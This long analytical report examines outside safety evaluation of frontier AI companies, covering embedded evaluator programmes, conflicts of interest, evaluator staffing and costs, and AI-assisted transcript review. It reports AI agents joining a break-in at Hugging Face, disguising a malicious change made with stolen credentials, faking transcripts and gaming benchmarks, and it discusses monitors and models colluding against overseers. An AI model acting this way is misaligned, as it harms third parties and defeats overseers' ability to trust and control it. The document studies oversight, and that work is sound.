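- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than the last.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a model with radically new abilities or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

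They match the levels, by their own interpretation, to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which names the standards but does not specify what they require.

The time available limits what an evaluator can do at any level. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The longest assessments in the taxonomy last more than 20 working days, which is enough time to design new tests, fix faulty ones and rerun them.

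Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, a version that doesn't refuse requests could help a criminal, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Staff must also spend time supervising visitors. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with ordinary precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, escorted visits and a single staff contact for the evaluator. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, argues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an evaluator who works inside the developer can see more, under tighter security, than one who works remotely.

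### From reading reports to working inside

METR began working more closely with developers by checking their arguments. In October 2025 it published a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, the danger that a model deliberately undermines the people it works for. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy. Two months later METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

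The public could not have checked those passages, so it learned something new from the reviews. But METR was mainly judging whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. If a developer also left a damaging fact out of the unredacted copy, a reviewer might never learn of it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a separate project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR chose the question, which was whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm, and grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity. It wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, the companies could decide which non-public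 evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

METR also stated that none of the other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Readers cannot verify this, but they learn more from it than from the redactions alone, and METR's reputation would suffer if it proved false.

Evaluators also began to work on site. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its agents. A similar pilot ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI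 received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the evaluators were not free to say what OpenAI had cut.

The evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Anyone else therefore had to rely on the evaluators' account of the weaknesses and OpenAI's account of the fixes.

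### Six days to investigate an attack

That summer OpenAI also let two METR staff and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had two days on site at first and six in total over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

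The agents had left far more material than three people could read in that time, so the investigators had other AI agents do much of the analysis. They acknowledged in their report that these other agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that their work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study".

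An incomplete investigation can still establish a great deal about an event that is known to have happened. The investigators had records of the attack and could check an agent's summary against the original messages. A short search is much weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong, because nobody knows what the AI analysts missed.

### The promises of September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to hosting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent auditors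 or evaluators. A company could honour that pledge while giving them much less than employee-like access.

Researchers quickly proposed what the promises should mean in practice. GovAI recommended continuous assessments covering at least how a company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. It also recommended detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way for evaluators to raise an alarm. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not influence decisions.

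Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public without revealing what they covered.

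Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, so METR's terms seem to have improved through negotiation. An evaluator with less standing might not have got the same terms. Anthropic's scheme has three tiers, and METR was the only evaluator in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the lowest tier, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

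UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison weakened Anthropic's case. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and six people with an employee's access would have far more documents than they could read. Greenblatt's experience with AI analysts suggests that delegating the reading to AI would not yet solve the problem.

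Still, METR went from reviewing a report in March to working inside the company in October. A developer that decides to widen access can do so within months, even if other factors slow the development of AI evaluation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI had supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, mostly of what the models could do. The new assessments concentrated on how models behaved during training and internal use.

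Apollo's six researchers would spend four months examining four claims: that training had not encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests did not lead them to do so, that models had not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR would look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and could choose what to investigate within that run. OpenAI and METR had reached only preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

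In the table, a dash marks a term that is unknown.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | — | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027 | — |
| Staff | Six | Six | — | Number unknown; OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, training records and checkpoints relevant to the four claims | Checkpoints, records and monitoring data from one training run | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Models' internals during training |
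| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | — | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | — |
| Payment | — | — | — | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
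| Editorial control | METR | Apollo, with limits on using what employees say | METR publishes its findings | Transluce | Goodfire publishes findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The details come from the companies' and evaluators' announcements and from press reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard.

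Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because one purpose of embedding evaluators is to examine models before release. If Transluce found a problem in such a model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not.

Under Apollo's rule about employees, if an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless it establishes the fact from other evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when an employee's word is the only evidence for it.

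### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics said that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might see what staff were worried about before anyone drafted an official account. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

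Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires employee-level access, according to TecnoAndroid, and describes its pilot as a first step. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

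In reply, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for judging its safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships and help develop good practice. The company added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

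OpenAI is right that the field has no agreed standard for embedded evaluations, though GovAI, Apollo and METR had made proposals, and AEF-1 set minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in general. The lack of a standard can explain why two companies' arrangements differ, but not why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. Anthropic also had no standard to follow, yet it had given METR broader access a month earlier.

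OpenAI's better argument is about security. Reuters reported that developers feared evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and METR now has staff inside Anthropic while it assesses OpenAI. A company could reasonably keep such an evaluator away from its model designs. But security seems a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees an evaluator may talk to, since METR had proposed private interviews and OpenAI would still have the right to redact the report.

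Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme and agrees that it falls short of the pledge. Both judgements seem right. With training records and checkpoints, Apollo may be able to refute a claim that no outsider could test before. But OpenAI agreed the claims in advance, so the assessment could miss a danger that none of them covers. As Von Arx said, employees help an evaluator find its blind spots.

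### Three dismissals

In early October, between the September promises and these agreements, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the breach went beyond what the three had described and was unrelated to raising safety concerns. It did not say what the information was. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI accused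 them of passing material to an outside safety organisation, among other things.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

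On 8 October the three researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI replied the next day that it was finalising contracts with assessors. It signed them, which counts against Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR altogether, but the narrower access partly supports that fear.

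Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the three broke a reasonable rule. Even if OpenAI was right, employees now know that three colleagues who dealt with safety organisations lost their jobs over information they handled, and they don't know exactly what was forbidden. A cautious employee will say less to an evaluator, even about things the company would have allowed them to discuss. OpenAI could reduce this harm by publishing what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

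### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Any company that hires its own examiner creates a conflict of interest, as Enron's auditor showed. The examiner wants to be hired again, and a harsh report could make that less likely. According to a summary of OpenAI's policy by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI gives outside assessors money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to how favourable the results are. This policy rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it does not guarantee that an assessor who writes a harsh one will be hired again.

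Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, but it hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. A non-profit that studies advanced models needs access to them to publish research and to attract staff and donors. Even if nobody asks it to, it could soften a report to protect that access. NDTV reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers.

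Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. This test is sensible but can be awkward to apply. Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic has named, has had a commercial partnership with it since late 2025 to help businesses adopt its models. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also in question. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work could improve OpenAI's models a great deal, but it is closer to consulting than to independent assessment.

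Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are the usual warning about such arrangements. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. Agencies then began to charge the borrowers, who could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor rating. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Payment by borrowers was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices.

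Unlike rating agencies, which earned large fees from a few big banks, some AI evaluators take no fees. But mistakes in AI evaluation are harder to detect. Everyone can see when a borrower defaults, so investors can check a rating agency's record over the years. If an AI evaluator overlooks a dangerous ability and nobody happens to use it, the mistake may never come to light.

#### Pooled funding

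Developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to choose and pay evaluators. There is good evidence from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that this kind of arrangement can work. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to about half the factories. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that their readings might be rechecked. They were about 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so the pooled money may have mattered less than the rechecking.

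Pollution auditors could take a reading at any chimney with standard equipment. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so random assignment might send a biologist to examine a monitoring system. A few developers would supply most of the money for a pooled fund, and they would expect a say in who ran it. Pooled funding also doesn't guarantee access, since a developer could pay its share and still limit the evaluator to six weeks and a list of approved employees. Established interests may resist too. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to study a system for assigning rating agencies to complex securities. The commission completed the study but never adopted such a system.

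#### Several evaluators

A company that hosts several evaluators cannot hide a problem by persuading one of them to overlook it. OpenAI says it will keep working with multiple third parties to build a range of expertise. But its four assessors mostly examine different things, so most questions still get only one outside answer. To check each other's findings, two evaluators would have to study the same claim separately, as testers do when they use two red teams to estimate how many flaws both have missed.

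Competition can also make evaluators more lenient if the company being evaluated picks among them. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch won business from the two largest credit rating agencies, those agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Each extra evaluator also takes up the developer's staff time and adds more people who could leak its secrets.

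#### Disclosure

Evaluators can publish the terms they worked under, which takes little effort and needs no new institution. Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused, Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and METR can challenge Anthropic's redactions in public. These rights clearly improve on OpenAI's summer pilot, in which evaluators could not reveal what the company had removed.

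When evaluators disclose that they were refused access, readers learn that evidence is missing but not what it would have shown. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused access to a set of training records has to guess whether the company was protecting a trade secret or hiding a problem. An evaluator who wants access again next year may also understate how serious a refusal was.

Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compared its evaluators, are in a stronger position because they have a legal right to enter banks. A bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them when it dislikes their questions, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by agreement. The EU's draft rule on access to models would give the European Commission powers closer to an examiner's, but the Commission would still need people who know how to use those powers.

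## The skills, people and money that evaluation needs

Using access well takes skills that no single profession covers. Machine-learning engineers get the model running and bring out its full ability. Statisticians design the experiment and work out how much of the result could be due to chance. Measurement specialists decide what a score means, and experts in the hazard know what would count as dangerous. Auditors trace claims back to evidence, and security staff protect the developer's secrets and any hazardous material the test produces.

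The hazard experts change most from one evaluation to the next. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines for policymakers by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues. They want evaluations to draw on experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. A clinician, for example, might notice that a chatbot is encouraging a user's delusion in a conversation that an engineer would mark as friendly and helpful.

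### A test of novices in a laboratory

Suppose evaluators want to know whether an unreleased model would help untrained people do the kind of laboratory work that a biological weapon requires. They recruit 100 novices, give half the model and the other half ordinary internet search, and count how many in each group complete a procedure. Researchers have run a trial like this, but the numbers here are invented.

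A biologist has to choose the procedure, because it must be harmless yet demand the same practical skills as the dangerous work. An engineer working alone might pick something easy to score that any beginner could learn from a video. The groups with and without the model would then both succeed, and the model would seem to make no difference.

The measurement specialist decides what counts as help. Having experts grade the novices' written plans would be cheap, but like the 200 laboratory questions, it would measure skill on paper and could badly overstate the danger. Checking whether the procedure worked is better evidence, though it is still weak evidence about a weapon if beginners usually fail at different steps when making one.

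The engineer obtains a version of the model without trained refusals and makes sure the developer doesn't replace it during the study. If a safety filter blocked a fifth of the novices' questions and nobody noticed, the study would partly measure the filter. Someone also has to teach the novices to use the model, because people who ask poor questions get less help.

The statistician assigns people to the two groups at random and works out how many are needed. Suppose 5 of the 50 novices with internet search succeed, and 10 of the 50 with the model. The success rate has doubled, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the model may have had no effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 10 to 20 per cent, each group needs about

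*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

people. Without this calculation, the evaluators could spend months on the study and report "no significant effect", which the developer might then quote as evidence of safety.

Audit practice matters once the study is under way, because someone has to check that it follows the plan. Suppose a quarter of the people in the search group secretly use another chatbot on their phones, and it helps them as much as the model would. The group's expected success rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. An auditor would look for this and record it, and would also make sure that the people judging the results don't know who had the model.

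By the end of the study, the evaluators hold hundreds of hours of conversations in which a model teaches beginners to do sensitive work. If the conversations leaked, the study could help the people it was meant to guard against, and other developers might refuse to give evaluators access to their models. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

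Few organisations employ all these people, so testing organisations specialise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists one set of outside testers by subject: SecureBio for biology, Pattern Labs for hacking, METR for sabotage and the automation of AI research, and Apollo Research for deception. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia, which can fill the gaps but creates more handovers. In the laboratory study, for example, a biologist at one firm may not know that a filter exists, and an engineer at another may not realise which blocked questions mattered.

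### How people become evaluators

There is no standard route into evaluation work. Beth Barnes spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, left in the summer of 2022 and started METR alone. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled the organisation in 2024, when it had 20 employees. The four researchers the reporter met in Berkeley were all in their twenties.

METR also used to recruit through bounties, inviting outsiders to attempt paid work. An old hiring page says it might consider people who did especially well for full-time jobs. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its hires that spring included researchers from leading PhD programmes, contractors who had built its computing infrastructure, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another non-profit.

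METR assesses candidates for research jobs mainly through work tests, usually followed by an in-person trial, according to its advert *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. That job pays $250,000 to $450,000 a year. A second advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, offers $286,000 to $503,000 for someone to run models on tasks, check the results and communicate them. The job requires strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail, while research judgement and clear writing are "nice to haves". Salaries this high suggest that METR is competing with AI companies for the same engineers.

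Many people with the right experience have worked for those companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that these recruits may still own shares in a former employer that they cannot sell for some time. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs in either direction. Cooling-off periods make evaluators more independent, but they shrink an already small pool of candidates, at least for a while.

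Training exists for parts of the job. ARENA, a programme in London, teaches programmers to build and run evaluations, and ISACA, a professional body for auditors of computer systems, introduced a certificate in AI auditing in 2025. Completing either doesn't prove that someone can find a hidden danger in an unreleased model. METR's work tests come closer because candidates have to do the work, but an outside regulator can't rely on one employer's private hiring process. California's new register will list AI auditors but won't train them. The state's governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate audit, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

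Nobody has published a good count of how many evaluators the field lacks, and the best evidence of a shortage comes from evaluators. METR admits in its advert for an evaluation engineer that it does not yet run evaluations with the "scale, reliability, and speed" needed for a formal role in regulation.

### How many people, and how much money

The table below gives figures for METR and Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries. These figures come from an October report by CNBC (2026) on the small groups that AI companies had turned to for help. The table also includes older figures for the two government institutes, whose present size may be quite different.

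| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 20 in 2024; fewer than 50 full-time in October 2026 | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024; about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026 |
| Vals AI | About 30, up from 8 earlier in 2026 | $40 million funding round in August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two dozen researchers in February 2024 | £100 million in initial public funding, announced in 2023 |
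| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unknown | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, under its earlier name |
| Leading AI companies | Thousands each | Tens of billions of dollars raised |

CNBC counts Apollo Research and Transluce among the same handful of small groups but doesn't give their sizes. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI alone takes six researchers four months.

Evaluators don't need to be as large as developers, because they don't have to repeat the developers' work. A financial auditor is also much smaller than a bank. But METR has few staff for the amount of work it does. Between March and early November 2026, it published at least ten assessments, including four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two tests of new models before release. The six people it placed inside Anthropic in October are more than a tenth of its full-time staff.

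METR has money to hire more people. If each of 50 employees cost $500,000 a year including overheads, $71 million would pay for nearly three years. Smaller evaluators may lack similar funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, expects an "influx of capital".

The American centre has tried to stretch its resources by working through a private company. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI describes a plan in which the government helps to create tests and Scale runs them for developers, who can choose whether to share the results. Scale argues that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would take a lot of money and time. Scale has an interest in this argument, but the argument is plausible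 for routine tests. The government would still need its own experts to judge whether Scale had run the tests well.

### What it costs to run an evaluation

Older language benchmarks were almost free to use, and a researcher could download one to a laptop and run it in a few hours. By 2022, Stanford had built HELM, which compares models on a broad range of tasks. Weidinger and colleagues report that running it once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models. The open models needed 20,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or more than two years on a single chip. The fees exclude Anthropic's and Microsoft's models, which the companies let the team use for free.

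For comparison, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). HELM's costs came from running models on set questions, whereas METR spent many of its credits on having AI agents read records of what other agents had done.

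At METR's advertised salaries for evaluation engineers, three people working on site for six days would cost roughly $20,000 to $35,000. The computing therefore cost more than ten times as much as their time at OpenAI, though this leaves out their work elsewhere. An evaluator who uses AI to save labour could face a much larger computing bill.

METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts model access and credits from developers, according to its *Featured Research*. Without free credits, the August investigation would have cost about 3 per cent of the contributions METR received in 2024. A smaller non-profit might not have been able to do it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is in a similar range.

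### Whether AI can supply the missing labour

Evaluators have more to read than they used to. When a chatbot answers a multiple-choice question, a program can mark the answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and the final score does not show whether it solved the task, cheated or failed because a tool was broken. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from Britain's AISI, recommends studying the transcript, a log of the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. AISI says this has helped it catch problems that would have undermined its claims about what models can do.

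*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes a Princeton project with about 25,000 agent runs. The team used Docent, an AI tool for reading transcripts, to analyse 2,184 of them. Some agents had taken shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a benchmark's own page in a web search and took the answer from it. DeepSeek V3 was supposed to reproduce a scientific paper's results, but when a file failed to load, it wrote in a value instead. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need nine working weeks to read the 2,184 and about two years to read the whole set.

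The August investigation was a harder test of this approach. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they called the AI agents that helped them read this material "often-unreliable". One program, which sorted the messages by topic, confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs so often that the investigators merged the two categories.

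A footnote in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quoted by readers in an online discussion of the report, describes a more serious mistake by an AI analyst. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that the agent was being malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to check, it replied that the first may have *overstated* the problem, since other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no outright lies and had no specific evidence that either analyst had softened its account on purpose.

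Some readers objected that the investigators had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also played a minor part in the attack. One reader argued that this method would fail completely if models ever cooperated against their overseers. In a post reproduced by The Code, an investigator responded to this kind of worry, writing that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AIs it used and had reached a fairly good overall understanding of how the agents reasoned. The investigator also warned that such work seemed likely to get harder.

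AI analysts are safer for some questions than for others. People can estimate how common a behaviour is by reading a small random sample. METR reports that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that could be traced back to one organising agent, which puts the true share between about 17 and 48 per cent, a rough but useful estimate. But a small sample will probably miss a rare event. If one transcript out of 1,300 contains the crucial evidence, a random sample of 30 has only a 2.3 per cent chance of including it. A person or an AI has to search the rest, and this is where a biased or careless AI analyst could do the most damage without anyone noticing.

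Evaluators could measure that danger with positive controls, by planting transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and counting how many the AI analyst flags. They could also give the same transcripts to a model from another company, which is less likely to share the first model's blind spots. Neither method helps if the records are false. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

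Other evidence from 2026 suggests which jobs evaluators can hand over to AI. METR's progress report found that agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker when a task required strategic judgement or a good model of an adversary. An evaluator's work includes both kinds of task. AI can already write much of the code that runs a test and find many of the faulty tasks in a benchmark, as it did with SWE-bench Pro, but METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed.

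In the laboratory study, AI could therefore build the chat system, check the logs for blocked questions and draft the statistical analysis. The biologist would still have to choose the procedure, and someone would have to watch for phones. Using AI analysts also adds work, because people have to check them, and they need to know the subject well enough to spot a plausible but misleading summary.

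Shared software saves labour with less risk. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. Hawk is built on Inspect, the British institute's free platform. New evaluators who adopt these tools don't have to hire engineers to build their own.

### Whether access or capacity is the tighter limit

METR used to argue that companies' reluctance to share access and information held evaluation back more than its own lack of staff or expertise. It conceded that its capacity was somewhat limited and that it could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice. But some useful work needs very few people, such as reviewing a company's test plan or placing one employee inside the company to observe. METR thought it would be misleading for a company to say that it wanted outside oversight but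 could find nobody to do it.

Others see the shortage of evaluators as the main problem. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the ecosystem was "not robust enough right now". CNBC cited METR's small staff as an example.

METR's argument was convincing when companies offered so little access that even a small team had spare time. By late 2026, whether more staff would help depended on the company. Anthropic had given six METR staff more documents than they could read, so extra people would help. At OpenAI, assessors could not read staff messages or speak freely to employees, and hiring more assessors would not change that.

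The August investigation ran into both limits. A larger team could have read more transcripts itself and caught more of the AI analysts' mistakes. But it could not have queried the internal model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away, or investigated earlier break-ins that OpenAI had excluded from the scope.

Outside evaluators' access to AI companies can improve faster than their capacity. A chief executive can grant access in a day, but METR took more than two years to grow from 20 employees to fewer than 50. Still, evaluating the most advanced companies would not take many people. Teams of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would require 36 people, or 72 if two separate teams checked each other's work. The money to pay 72 people already exists, but it will be harder to find that many who have investigated an AI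 system before. The quickest way to train more may be to let newcomers join the few teams already inside the companies.

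## Whether evaluation can keep pace with the systems it measures

Finding and training more evaluators takes time, and premise (5) of the pessimistic argument is that AI systems change within months. How much this matters depends on which parts of an evaluation people have to redo for each new model. They can reuse a reporting form for many models, but may have to replace a set of test questions after one or two.

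### How fast the systems change

The most common measure of the pace of AI progress is how long METR's time horizon takes to double. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) introduced the measure, estimating that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noting that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks. The table's last column converts the newer doubling time into growth per year.

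| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

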